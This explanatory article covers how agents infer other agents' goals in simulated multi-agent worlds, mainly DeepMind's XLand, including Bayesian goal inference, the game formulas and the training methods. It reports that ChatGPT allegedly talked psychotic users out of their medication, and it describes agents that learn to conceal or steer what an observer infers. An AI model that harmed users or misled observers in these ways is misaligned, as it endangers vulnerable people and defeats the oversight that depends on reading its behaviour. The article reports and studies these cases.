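# Training agents to learn other agents' goals in simulated multi-agent worlds such as XLand

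## What does it mean for an agent to learn another agent's goal?

Goal inference means estimating what another agent is trying to achieve from what that agent does or says. Psychologists study it in people, and computer scientists train and test artificial agents to do it in simulated worlds where several agents act at once. The AI laboratory DeepMind presented one such environment, XLand, in 2021. XLand generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games in which each player sees only its own goal.

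Learning another agent's goal is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people they work for intend. Users rarely state everything they want, so an assistant has to infer the rest. Simulated worlds whose agents have hidden goals might help train such an assistant, or at least test one. How much they can help depends on what "learning another agent's goal" means, because an agent can have information about a goal without acting on it, and can act on that information without helping the other agent.

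### Agents, rewards and episodes

An *agent* is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network in current systems, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Everything outside the agent is its *environment*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the environment presents a state, the agent acts, and the environment returns a number called the *reward* and moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for adjusting a policy by trial and error to earn more reward per episode.

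According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". In this minimal sense of "goal", saying that a player wants the purple sphere means only that its reward depends on the sphere.

In XLand, a player's goal is a statement about the physical world, for example that the player is near a purple sphere. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes episodes of 900 steps, or two minutes of real time, in which the reward at each step is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The player receives its own goal, a first-person picture of its surroundings and some readings about its own body, such as whether it is holding something. It does not receive the goals of its *co-players*, the other agents in the episode. Because the player sees only part of the state, which is called *partial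 observation*, it needs memory to keep track of things like a co-player that has just carried the sphere behind a wall.

Learning becomes harder when the co-players are learning too. For any one agent, the others are part of the environment, and their policies change during training, so past experience may no longer reflect how they behave. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the problem in a very small game. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there. If the speaker sends the right signal while the listener is still moving at random, the speaker loses reward for a correct action. Under standard methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks, which is never very far from the right one. One such method brought the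 listener to the target in 32.0% of trials. The paper's own method, which during training gave each agent's critic (a network that estimates how much reward will follow) access to what all the agents saw and did, reached 84.0%. So making an agent's reward depend on what another agent knows is not enough by itself to make it attend to that knowledge.

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies or earlier versions of itself, so its co-players improve as it does. AlphaZero learned this way, and according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), it started with only the basic rules and went on to beat world-champion programs in chess, shogi and Go. But an agent trained only with versions of itself may fail against co-players that behave differently. *Procedural generation* addresses a related weakness by using an algorithm to create worlds, levels or tasks,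 so that the agent meets many different ones instead of a fixed set. If the co-player wanted the purple sphere in every episode, the learner could memorise that goal without watching the co-player.

### Carrying, using and serving

Stooke and colleagues illustrate XLand with a two-player game that is useful for distinguishing three achievements. The red player's goal is to put a purple sphere near a black pyramid, and the blue player's is to see the red player or stand on an orange floor.

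Suppose Blue watches Red set off towards the purple sphere. If one could then tell from the activity in Blue's network that Red is after the sphere, Blue is *carrying* information about Red's goal. Blue is *using* that information if it moves to a spot with a clear view of the sphere and waits there, which keeps Red in sight for most of the episode and earns Blue a reward at each of those steps. But Blue's reward is the same whether or not Red gets the sphere to the pyramid. If the sphere rolls off a ledge and Red stands stuck in plain view, Blue loses no reward, so it has no reason to fetch the sphere.

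*Serving* Red's goal would mean acting to meet it because it is Red's. Changing the game would show whether Blue was doing this. If Red's goal changed, a Blue that served Red's goals would help with the new one. It would help even if that meant losing sight of Red, whereas the Blue of the original game would stay where it was.

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, use a model that puts this difference into a single number. A robot and a weaker character, a cube of cheese, move about a kitchen grid, and each may have a floor tile it wants to reach. The robot's total reward is

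$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{own}} + \rho \cdot r_{\text{cheese}},$$

where ρ (rho) can be −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3. With a positive ρ the robot helps, with zero it is indifferent, and with a negative ρ it hinders. A robot at −3 needs to know the cheese's goal exactly as well as a robot at +3, since it cannot block the way to a tile without knowing which tile. Blue, in the XLand scene, has a ρ of zero.

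A programmer can set ρ, but nobody can look it up in a trained network, and the network's behaviour may not be enough to infer it. In one of the animations, the robot was a helper, but the cheese reached its tile unaided and the robot went to a tile of its own. A simulated observer could not tell from this whether the robot was helpful or indifferent. The observer would have needed to see a situation in which helping and not helping require different actions.

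Experiments show that the first two achievements do not always occur together. The usual evidence for carrying is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's internal activations. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), agents had to spread out over several landmarks, and a simple linear probe on an agent's hidden layers could predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up covering. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, cautions that activations can contain information that the rest of the computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing.

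Some language models can predict what another agent will do but fail to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had several models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play would score 1 per round and choosing evenly among the three moves would score about 0. Meta's Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but when asked to play, it fell short of perfect play by 0.971 per round, hardly better than chance. Had it played the winning reply to its own predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.048. Those models date from 2023, but a newer benchmark shows a similar gap. In *EnactToM* (2026), where several agents must coordinate while knowing different things, Google's Gemini-Pro correctly answered 63.3% of questions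 about others' beliefs on the hard tasks but completed only 6.7% of the tasks themselves. This result is harder to interpret than the Rock, Paper, Scissors one, because a long task can fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

An agent can use what it learns about another agent's goal without helping to achieve that goal, and many games require this. In "keep-away", a game by Lowe and colleagues, some agents know which landmark is the target and earn reward for being close to it. Their adversaries don't know the target and have to infer it from the others' movements, so that they can push them away and occupy it. The game therefore rewards adversaries for inferring the others' goal and frustrating it. However, Lowe and colleagues scored the play without examining what the adversaries' networks contained, so some of the success may have come from pushing whichever agent was nearest.

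Advocates who warn about advanced AI rely heavily on the same distinction. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, separates understanding a moral precept from being motivated to act on it. Its example is that ChatGPT seems to understand that psychotic people should take their medication, yet, according to the page, talks some of them out of it. This is an anecdote, and the behaviour could have other causes, such as a failure to recognise the situation, but the logical point does not depend on the example.

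### Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule

The standard account of how an observer should infer a goal comes from probability theory. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal *g* after the observer has seen an action *a*:

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

*P(g)* is the *prior*, the observer's belief before the action. *P(a | g)* is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with goal *g* would take this action. Dividing by the sum over all goals under consideration makes the resulting beliefs add up to 1.

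Suppose Blue believes Red has one of two goals, one involving the purple sphere and the other a yellow sphere, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. If Red has the purple goal, it steps towards the purple sphere with probability 0.8. If Red has the yellow goal, it takes the same step with probability 0.4, perhaps because the two routes partly overlap. Red takes one step towards the purple sphere. The purple goal now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the yellow goal a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so Blue gives the purple goal a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. After each further step, Blue multiplies each goal's weight by the probability of that step under that goal.

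| Steps towards the purple sphere | Weight of purple goal | Weight of yellow goal | Belief in purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.032 | 8/9 |

Each step doubles the odds in favour of purple. A step in the other direction changes the odds more, dividing them by three, because its probability is 0.2 under the purple goal and 0.6 under the yellow. If Red's third step had gone that way, the belief in purple would have dropped from 4/5 to 4/7.

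Everything hangs on the 0.8 and the 0.4, and those come from an assumption about how rationally Red acts. The common choice is a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, one that usually picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones:

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_g(s,a)}{T}\right).$$

*Q* measures how good action *a* is in state *s* for an agent with goal *g*, and the temperature *T* sets how noisy the agent's choices are. When *T* is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action. When *T* is very high, it acts almost at random, so watching it reveals almost nothing about its goal. If Red has only two moves, towards the purple sphere or away from it, doubling *T* changes the 0.8 to 0.67 and the 0.4 to 0.45, and the same three steps raise the belief to 0.77 instead of 0.89. An observer who assumes a lower *T* than Red's real one will therefore become too confident about Red's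 goal.

In simple settings, the method closely matches how people infer goals. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot working together to reach one of four gems. From the actions alone, their Bayesian model gave the right gem an average probability of 0.25 at the start, 0.55 midway and 0.98 at the end, and its judgements correlated with people's at 0.925. With a single spoken instruction at the outset, the starting probability was 0.64. However, the animations came from an automated planner, with some editing by hand, so they mostly showed the kind of actor the model suits. The researchers acknowledge that the inference can be wrong when the human merely stands idle for a few extra steps. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out a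 deeper limitation, that the Boltzmann model allows only for errors in carrying out single actions, while people also mistake their goals and make bad plans.

The calculation also assumes that the true goal is on the observer's list and that Red is not choosing its actions to influence what the observer infers. Chandra and colleagues compute action sequences that do steer an observer's inference, including one in which a robot looks helpful for the first half of the story but is later revealed to have been hindering throughout. Trained agents can learn something similar without anyone scripting it. In another of the games by Lowe and colleagues, agents lost reward whenever an adversary came near their target. They learned to spread out over both landmarks about 94% of the time, so that their positions did not reveal which one was the target.

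A trained network need not contain anything resembling this calculation. Riemer and colleagues note that a system can predict another agent perfectly from a variable that is only correlated with the one the agent is acting on. A belief of 8/9 also doesn't determine what the observer will do next, because a Blue with a positive ρ and a Blue with a negative ρ can hold the same belief but act differently.

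### Why compare this with reward models

Many AI assistants learn what people want differently, through a *reward model*, a network trained on people's judgements of outputs, typically on which of two answers they preferred. The reward model scores new outputs by estimating how people would judge them, and those scores serve as the reward for training the assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the reward model as replacing the reward that the environment provides in a game, except that developers have to learn it from data.

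Training agents in simulated worlds and training with reward models are both attempts to get a system to act on somebody else's wishes. The designer of a simulated world wrote every agent's goal, so they can check, step by step, whether a helper inferred another agent's goal correctly and whether that agent achieved it. But those goals concern objects such as spheres and pyramids. A reward model draws on real people's judgements about things they care about, but its developers have no record of the correct goals to check against. When a system scores well, they still have to ask whether the output was good or the reward model's estimate was wrong.

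*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts the person's role in training on human feedback with their role in assistance games. A person giving feedback judges the assistant from outside the environment, whereas in an assistance game the person is another agent in the same environment and the assistant earns reward only by that person's standard.

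## How does XLand generate worlds, games and other players?

XLand builds every task from a world, a game and a set of co-players. Stooke and colleagues write a task as

$$x = \big(w,\ (g_1, \dots, g_n),\ (\pi_2, \dots, \pi_n)\big),$$

where *w* is the world, *gᵢ* is the goal of player *i*, and *πᵢ* is that player's policy. Player 1 is the agent under study, so its policy is not part of the task. Changing any of the three parts can change what the agent ought to do. Suppose its goal is to hold either a purple sphere or a yellow one. If both are in view, it should take the nearer. If a co-player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should probably go for the yellow one.

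Because the task fixes the co-players' policies, the agent formally faces a single-player problem. This avoids the difficulty Lowe and colleagues demonstrated, where partners keep changing while the agent learns. It also makes a co-player's goal one more unseen feature of the environment, like an object behind a wall, so the agent can score well without treating it as a goal.

### Worlds

A world consists of the terrain, the positions of objects and players, and the players' equipment at the start of an episode. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse fills a rectangular grid with tiles, which are flat floors at different heights, ramps and diagonal pieces. It picks a square, chooses a tile for it at random, rules out neighbouring tiles that would not connect, and repeats until the grid is full. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playable area. Stooke and colleagues estimate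 that a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ different terrains. A second program scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow.

There are up to three players, coloured blue, red and green, and each carries one of two gadgets. Stooke and colleagues describe a freeze gadget, which holds an object in place for five seconds, and a tagging gadget, which removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

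The researchers produced worlds that are hard to navigate by developing them alongside an agent. The agent trained alone to find one particular object, starting in an open room. At intervals, a program made a small change to one of the current worlds, and the agent played the new version 100 times. The new world joined the training set if the agent found the object in at least one but fewer than half of those episodes. As the agent improved, the worlds that remained in the set came to have long routes, forks and narrow paths. The researchers then drew worlds from the whole history of this process so that the main agents encountered both simple and difficult terrain.

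### Goals

XLand's goal language has four relations. *Near* means within one metre, *on* means touching a floor of a given colour, and *see* and *hold* have roughly their everyday meanings. Applying these relations to the players, objects and floors gives 212 statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere", and a goal can also use the negation of any statement. Statements joined by "and" form an *option*, and a goal is one or more options joined by "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it.

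The reward for a goal *g* in state *s* is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s),$$

where *φᵢⱼ(s)* is 1 if the *j*-th statement of the *i*-th option is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only when every statement in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is satisfied. A player's total reward for an episode is thus the number of steps, from 0 to 900, on which its goal held. With three options of three statements each, the language can express more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

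A player sees neither its co-players' goals nor its own reward. It has to recognise from what it sees that its own goal has been met. It can learn what a co-player wants only from the co-player's behaviour or from regularities in how XLand pairs goals.

XLand's method of generating games creates regularities between players' goals. Random drafts of two-player games are almost never fully competitive, so the program that writes games starts from a random draft and edits it towards a chosen level of competition. It can copy an option from one player's goal into the other's, either unchanged or with every statement reversed. An agent told to put the yellow cube on the orange floor therefore has some reason to expect that its co-player's goal involves the same cube, even before the co-player moves. In Bayesian terms, the agent's own goal informs its prior over the co-player's goal. An agent that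 rushes to guard the cube may be acting on this regularity rather than on anything it saw the co-player do.

All the statements in the language are about physical facts, and none means "the other player's goal is satisfied". A designer can give two players a common aim by writing the same statement about objects into both goals, but cannot give a player the goal of bringing about whatever its co-player wants, which is what an assistant would need.

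### Measuring how far goals conflict

Stooke and colleagues describe games with measures based on combinations of true and false statements. Let *N* be the number of combinations that can occur. *Exploration difficulty* is the fraction of them in which nobody earns a reward:

$$\kappa(G) = \frac{\#\{\text{combinations in which no player earns reward}\}}{N}.$$

*Cooperativeness* looks only at the remaining combinations and asks how many of them reward everyone:

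$$\text{coop}(G) = \frac{\#\{\text{combinations in which all players earn reward}\}}{\#\{\text{combinations in which at least one player earns reward}\}}.$$

*Competitiveness* is 1 minus cooperativeness.

In one example, the first player has to hold a yellow sphere and the second has to be near a yellow pyramid. Each condition can be true or false, which gives four combinations.

| First player holds the sphere | Second player is near the pyramid | Who earns reward |
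|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody |
| Yes | No | First player only |
| No | Yes | Second player only |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

One of the four combinations rewards neither player, so exploration difficulty is 1/4. Of the three that reward at least one player, one rewards both, so cooperativeness is 1/3 and competitiveness is 2/3.

That is a high figure for two players who have no reason to get in each other's way, since one can hold the sphere while the other stands by the pyramid. A game can be "competitive" by this measure without any conflict, because the measure counts every combination in which one player earns reward and the other does not, whether or not either player prevented the other from succeeding.

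The measures also don't reflect how hard a combination is to bring about. In one test, the agent had to place a purple cube near both a black and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. Only one of the eight true-or-false combinations of these three conditions satisfies the goal, and a far smaller share of physical arrangements does. The agent moved the cubes around for roughly 50 seconds before it found an arrangement that worked.

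### Familiar games as formulas

In hide and seek, the two goals are

$$g_1 = \text{see(me, opponent)}, \qquad g_2 = \neg\,\text{see(opponent, me)},$$

where ¬ means "not" and "me" always refers to the player whose goal it is. Both formulas are thus about the same fact, whether the seeker can see the hider. One player or the other earns reward at every step, so exploration difficulty is 0 and competitiveness is 1.

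However, a seeker cannot tell from its own goal that its co-player wants to hide. Stooke and colleagues excluded hide and seek from training, but the agents played games in which they had to see a co-player whose goal was something other than hiding. A seeker with the same goal may therefore face a co-player who is fleeing or one who is moving a cube.

Capture the cube, a simple version of capture the flag, gives each player a home floor:

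$$
\begin{aligned}
g_1 &= \text{on(black cube, blue floor)} \wedge \neg\,\text{on(black cube, red floor)},\\
g_2 &= \text{on(black cube, red floor)} \wedge \neg\,\text{on(black cube, blue floor)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The two goals can never hold together, so competitiveness is 1. Nobody earns reward if the cube is on neither floor or is touching both, which makes exploration difficulty 2/4, or 1/2. (Stooke and colleagues print 1/4, which does not follow from their definition. If the cube cannot touch both floors at once, the value is 1/3.)

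Their version of rock, paper, scissors uses three coloured spheres. Purple beats yellow, black beats purple and yellow beats black:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{rock} &= \text{hold(me, yellow)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, yellow)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, purple)},\\
\text{paper} &= \text{hold(me, purple)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, purple)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, black)},\\
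\text{scissors} &= \text{hold(me, black)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, black)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, yellow)},\\
g_1 = g_2 &= \text{rock} \vee \text{paper} \vee \text{scissors},
\end{aligned}
$$

where ∨ means "or". If each player holds at most one sphere, each has four possibilities, counting empty hands, and together they have 16. Nobody earns reward when both are empty-handed or when both hold the same sphere, which XLand's physics allows. That accounts for four combinations. In the other twelve, exactly one player earns reward, so exploration difficulty is 1/4 and competitiveness is 1.

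Here both players have the same formula, but their goals are completely opposed because each player's "me" is the other's "opponent". The formula also depends on what the opponent is *holding*, which a player can see, so knowing the opponent's goal would only help predict which sphere it will reach for next.

### Training the agents

Stooke and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning, with several further procedures that controlled which tasks the agents met and which agents survived.

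The agent's network has a memory that processes the images without any information about the goal. A separate part encodes the goal and uses it to select what is relevant from the memory. DeepMind calls this design a goal-attentive agent, or GOAT. The network makes the selection once for the whole goal and once for each option, and each time it estimates how much reward would follow. If one option looks better than the goal as a whole, the network shifts towards acting as though that option were its only goal. The reason is a simple inequality,

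$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(\hat g_i),$$

where *V\** is the reward that the best possible policy would earn and *ĝᵢ* is the *i*-th option on its own. A player who may satisfy any of several options can do at least as well as a player who has only one of them. In one test, the agent was about to take a black pyramid to an orange floor when it caught sight of a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, placing the pyramid near that sphere, jumped, and it did that instead.

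All of these parts of the network deal with the agent's own goal. Because the memory does not depend on that goal, the researchers could replace the goal partway through an episode. On 500 simple tasks with a motionless co-player, the agent then did almost as well as if it had started the episode with the new goal. The network has no corresponding part for co-players' goals, so any information about those goals would have to form in the general-purpose memory, without a signal that directly trains the network to represent them.

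A random task is usually too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so a filter chose the training tasks. For each proposed task, the filter compared ten episodes played by the agent with ten played by a control policy that acted at random. It accepted the task only if all three of these conditions held:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Pr[R_{\text{agent}} > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}},\\
&\Pr[R_{\text{agent}} > R_{\text{control}} + m_{>}] > m_{>\text{cont}},\\
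&V_{\text{control}} < m_{\text{cont}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

*R* is the reward in an episode, *V* is its average, and each *m* is an adjustable threshold. The first condition removes tasks on which the agent already scores well. The second removes tasks on which it cannot reliably beat random play, and the third removes tasks on which random play is good enough. For example, if *mₛ* is 450 and *m*-solved is 0.1, one episode in ten with a reward above 450 is enough to reject the task. Stooke and colleagues call the procedure *dynamic task generation* because the accepted tasks change as the agent improves.

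The best thresholds also change during training. *Population-based training* adjusts them by running several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperforms another, it replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly changes some of the copied settings.

The researchers needed a common scale to compare agents across thousands of different games. They divided an agent's score on each game by a reference score, the best that a mixture of existing agents could get on that game, and then looked at percentiles of the results. An agent whose 10th percentile is 50% reaches at least half the reference score on nine games out of ten. From the third generation on, an agent could replace another only if its scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles were at least as high, so excelling at a few games was not enough.

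At the start of training there was a more basic problem, which was that the agents seldom earned any reward at all. For the first two generations, the researchers therefore used *self reward-play*, which pays for changes in the reward:

$$r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|.$$

In self reward-play, an agent earns a reward of 1 when it satisfies its goal, another 1 when it undoes this, and so on. This encourages it to keep changing the world. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that moves things around may destroy a rewarding arrangement without noticing, which discourages it from touching anything.

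There were five generations of agents. Each generation after the first spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous one (a technique called distillation). From the third generation on, agents earned the ordinary reward. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of test tasks, but it scored 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of tasks and scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against other trained agents, not perfect play. According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds during 200 billion steps.

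Stooke and colleagues judged the remaining 5% of tasks to be impossible even for a human. One of these tasks had a physics fault. The others required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which is possible if the co-player cooperates. The claim that the agent scored on every solvable task therefore excludes the tasks that depended most directly on another player's cooperation.

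### Which parts of the training mattered

The researchers tested their method by removing parts of it. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the full method reached a participation rate (the share of tasks with any reward) of 84%. Participation fell significantly as they removed dynamic task generation and then self reward-play, and with both removed the agents learned nothing useful.

For later training, the researchers compared 10th-percentile scores after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attentive network with a simpler one lowered it by roughly another 30%. Removing only dynamic task generation lowered it by about 65%, more than any other single change. The researchers also trained the fourth generation for as long as the fifth, and the fifth still did better.

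None of these experiments isolates the effect of the co-players. In the first two comparisons, all the agents trained with a varied set of co-players. The fifth generation had one more co-player than the fourth, but it also had a new teacher to imitate. So the experiments show that choosing tasks well matters a great deal in XLand, but not how much an agent gains from training alongside others whose goals it cannot see.

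### Where the co-players came from

The first generation had only two kinds of co-player, one that did nothing and one that acted at random. Both ignored their goals, so agents in this generation had nothing to gain from inferring a co-player's goal.

After each generation, Stooke and colleagues added its best agent to the set of co-players. By the fifth generation, the set contained the motionless and random players and four trained agents. A trained agent acts according to its goal, so one network can behave in very many ways, such as heading for a yellow sphere in one episode and following another player in the next. The trained agents were the first co-players whose behaviour could reveal a goal. But two of the four came from the generations trained by self reward-play, which rewarded them for undoing their goals as well as achieving them. An observer who saw such an agent carry a cube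 onto the orange floor and then off again could easily misjudge its goal.

This is a form of self-play, since the trained co-players were earlier versions of the agent. The final test used a different set of seven fixed co-players: the motionless and random players again, plus agents from earlier phases of the project that had trained on simpler tasks. Combining these seven with 1,678 pairings of a world and a game gave 11,746 test tasks. The test therefore included co-players the agent had not met, but they came from the same laboratory and the same kind of environment.

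The mix of training games also changed. From the third generation on, the filter selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although nobody had set it to favour these. Stooke and colleagues interpret the change as a move towards harder problems, which fits the filter's purpose.

The third condition of the filter suggests another reason. Suppose both players' goal is to have the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere. A co-player that is good at moving objects will bring the two together by itself, so an agent acting at random will collect the same reward as a skilled one. The filter would then reject the task because the random control scores too well. This should happen more often as the co-players improve, so the filter probably removed many of the games in which an agent shares a goal with a competent co-player. If so, the agents got less and less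 practice at working with a co-player that shared their goal, even though this is the closest XLand comes to the relationship between an assistant and the person it works for.

### Later versions of XLand

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team introduced XLand 2.0 and trained an agent called AdA in it. The new environment adds *production rules*, each with a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of products. When the condition becomes true, the products replace the objects in the condition. The team puts the number of possible tasks at more than 10⁴⁰.

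The environment can hide all or part of a rule. A player may know only that a rule exists, or know which objects it involves but not whether they must be near each other or in some other relation. During training, the agent has one to six trials per episode, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, to find out. The world resets after each trial, but the agent's memory does not, so what it discovers in one trial can help in the next. Unlike the 2021 agents, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input. On tasks it had never seen, it adapted within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

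Much of the training method carries over from the first XLand. A filter still compares the agent with a control policy, which now does nothing, and a small teacher network guides the first 4 billion steps. A second method of choosing tasks keeps an archive of those where the agent seems to have the most room to improve. The team dropped population-based training and self reward-play, and replaced the old memory with a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

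XLand 2.0 keeps the original system of games and co-players, with one goal for each player, so it can still include co-players with hidden goals. But a task can have no co-players, and AdA mainly has to discover how objects behave. Repeated trials might suit goal inference, because an agent could watch what a co-player pursues in the first trial, then use the second to help it or to reach the goal first. In the original XLand, by contrast, the agent has to both watch and act within a single two-minute episode.

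Other projects in this line have moved further away from co-players. XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source environment that researchers outside DeepMind released in 2023, adapts the rules and goals of XLand 2.0 to small two-dimensional grids with a single agent. Genie 3, a DeepMind model from 2025, generates explorable worlds from a text description. These worlds may contain moving characters, but no formula specifies their goals, so there is no correct answer against which to check an inference about them. SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent from the same year, follows a person's instructions in video games and in worlds made by Genie 3, but that person states their goal openly.

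## Did XLand's agents learn what the other players wanted?

The 2021 experiments leave this question open. Stooke and colleagues measured how well the agents achieved their own goals and described how they behaved around other players. None of the tests distinguishes an agent that has inferred a co-player's goal from one that reacts only to where the co-player is and what it is holding, and several of the observations fit the merely reactive agent better.

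Stooke and colleagues list *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others want, believe or intend, among the abilities that XLand's players need. Hidden goals give players a reason to develop it. But a game can reward an ability without requiring it, so a high score does not show that an agent has theory of mind.

### What the scores measure

The final agent's 95% participation is a low bar, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. Its normalised scores, 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median, are harder to reach. For an agent with policy *π* and goal *g*, the normalised score is

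$$\text{score}(\pi, g) = \frac{\text{perf}(\pi, g)}{\max_{\pi'} \text{perf}(\pi', g)}, \qquad \text{perf}(\pi, g) = \min_{(\pi_i,\, g_i)} \mathbb{E}_w[R],$$

where *R* is the agent's reward in an episode, averaged over worlds *w*. The minimum is over the available co-players and their goals, so *perf* is what the agent earns in the least favourable company.

An agent can do well in the worst case by being careful around every co-player, without distinguishing their goals. Dividing its score by the reference score from other trained agents doesn't show whether it infers goals either. If none of those agents infers goals, an agent that doesn't infer them can still score 100% or more.

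Some of the test tasks also gave the agent nothing to infer. Two of the seven test co-players stood still or acted at random, whatever their goal. These two appeared in 3,356 of the 11,746 tasks.

The agent's normalised scores were higher in more competitive games. Better navigation would have this effect, even though these are the games where understanding an opponent's goal might seem most useful. In a capture-the-flag game, the best fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's cube but often failed to find its way back, while the fifth-generation agent usually returned.

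### Reacting to what others do

Stooke and colleagues report that the agent seeks out other players to see what they are doing, "irrespective of" those players' goals. It also tags a player who is holding an object relevant to the agent's own goal, whatever that player intends to do with it.

Suppose both players want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere, and the co-player is already carrying the pyramid there. An agent that had inferred the co-player's goal and used the information would let it continue. An agent following the rule "tag anyone who holds an object in my goal" would tag the co-player and send it back to the start. To follow this rule, an agent needs only to know its own goal and see who is holding what.

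Such a rule can work well if most of the players it affects are rivals. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten are rivals, and that tagging a rival gains 1 unit of reward while tagging a helper loses 1. Tagging everyone then gains an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per encounter. An agent that knew every co-player's goal and tagged only rivals would gain only slightly more, 0.9. If half the players were rivals, tagging everyone would gain nothing on average, while tagging only rivals would gain 0.5. XLand's training moved towards more competitive games, which probably weakened the incentive to tell helpers from rivals.

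The network is also trained directly to recognize visible facts. During training, a classifier attached to its memory learns to predict which statements in the agent's own goal are currently true. These can include statements about a co-player, such as that it is holding the purple sphere, but the classifier isn't trained to predict the co-player's goal. Stooke and colleagues mention earlier research that used other agents' goals, known in hindsight, as an extra training signal, and suggest that the approach could be applied to XLand.

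One of their hand-written tests shows how knowing the co-player's goal would have helped the agent. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, the co-player wanted only to hold the yellow sphere. The agent's best reply was to pick up the purple sphere, which beats yellow, and keep it, since the co-player would have had no reason to interfere. The fourth-generation agent tended to pick a sphere at random. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere and held on to it while the co-player tried to get it back. Neither agent specifically sought the purple one. Stealing the yellow sphere is a sensible response to seeing a co-player hold it, but a poor one if the co-player will keep wanting it for the rest of the episode.

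The final agent never earned any reward on six of the 42 hand-written tasks. Three of the six were physical problems, such as crossing a wide gap. In the other three, the agent had to get another player to a particular place. In two of these, the co-player's goal was to be near the agent, so walking to the target floor and waiting there should have been enough. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent as "lacking the theory-of-mind to manipulate the co-player's movements". They add that it could have experimented to find out what the co-player was doing, as it did with objects, but it didn't.

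After about 30 minutes of further training (100 million steps) on the easier of these two tasks, the agent reliably led the co-player to the target floor. This doesn't show that the agent had learned to infer the co-player's goal, because the co-player in this task always follows, and the agent could succeed just by learning to walk to that floor.

### Tests with pairs of agents

Stooke and colleagues also studied how social behaviour changed during training. They saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent, one every 10 billion steps, and had each copy play with all 13, including itself, which made 169 pairings per game. The copies had never trained with one another, so any change in their behaviour came from what they had learned in other games.

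The researchers ran hide and seek in 1,000 worlds for each pairing of agents, and later versions were better at both hiding and seeking. The final agent followed the hider closely, whereas the fourth-generation agent stood still once it had the hider in view and often lost sight of it. Following closely works whatever the other player's reason for moving, so the improvement is weak evidence that the agents learned to infer goals.

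A second game tested whether agents avoid conflict. The goals were

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_1 &= \text{on(purple sphere, orange floor)} \vee \text{on(yellow sphere, orange floor)},\\
g_2 &= \text{on(yellow sphere, grey floor)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

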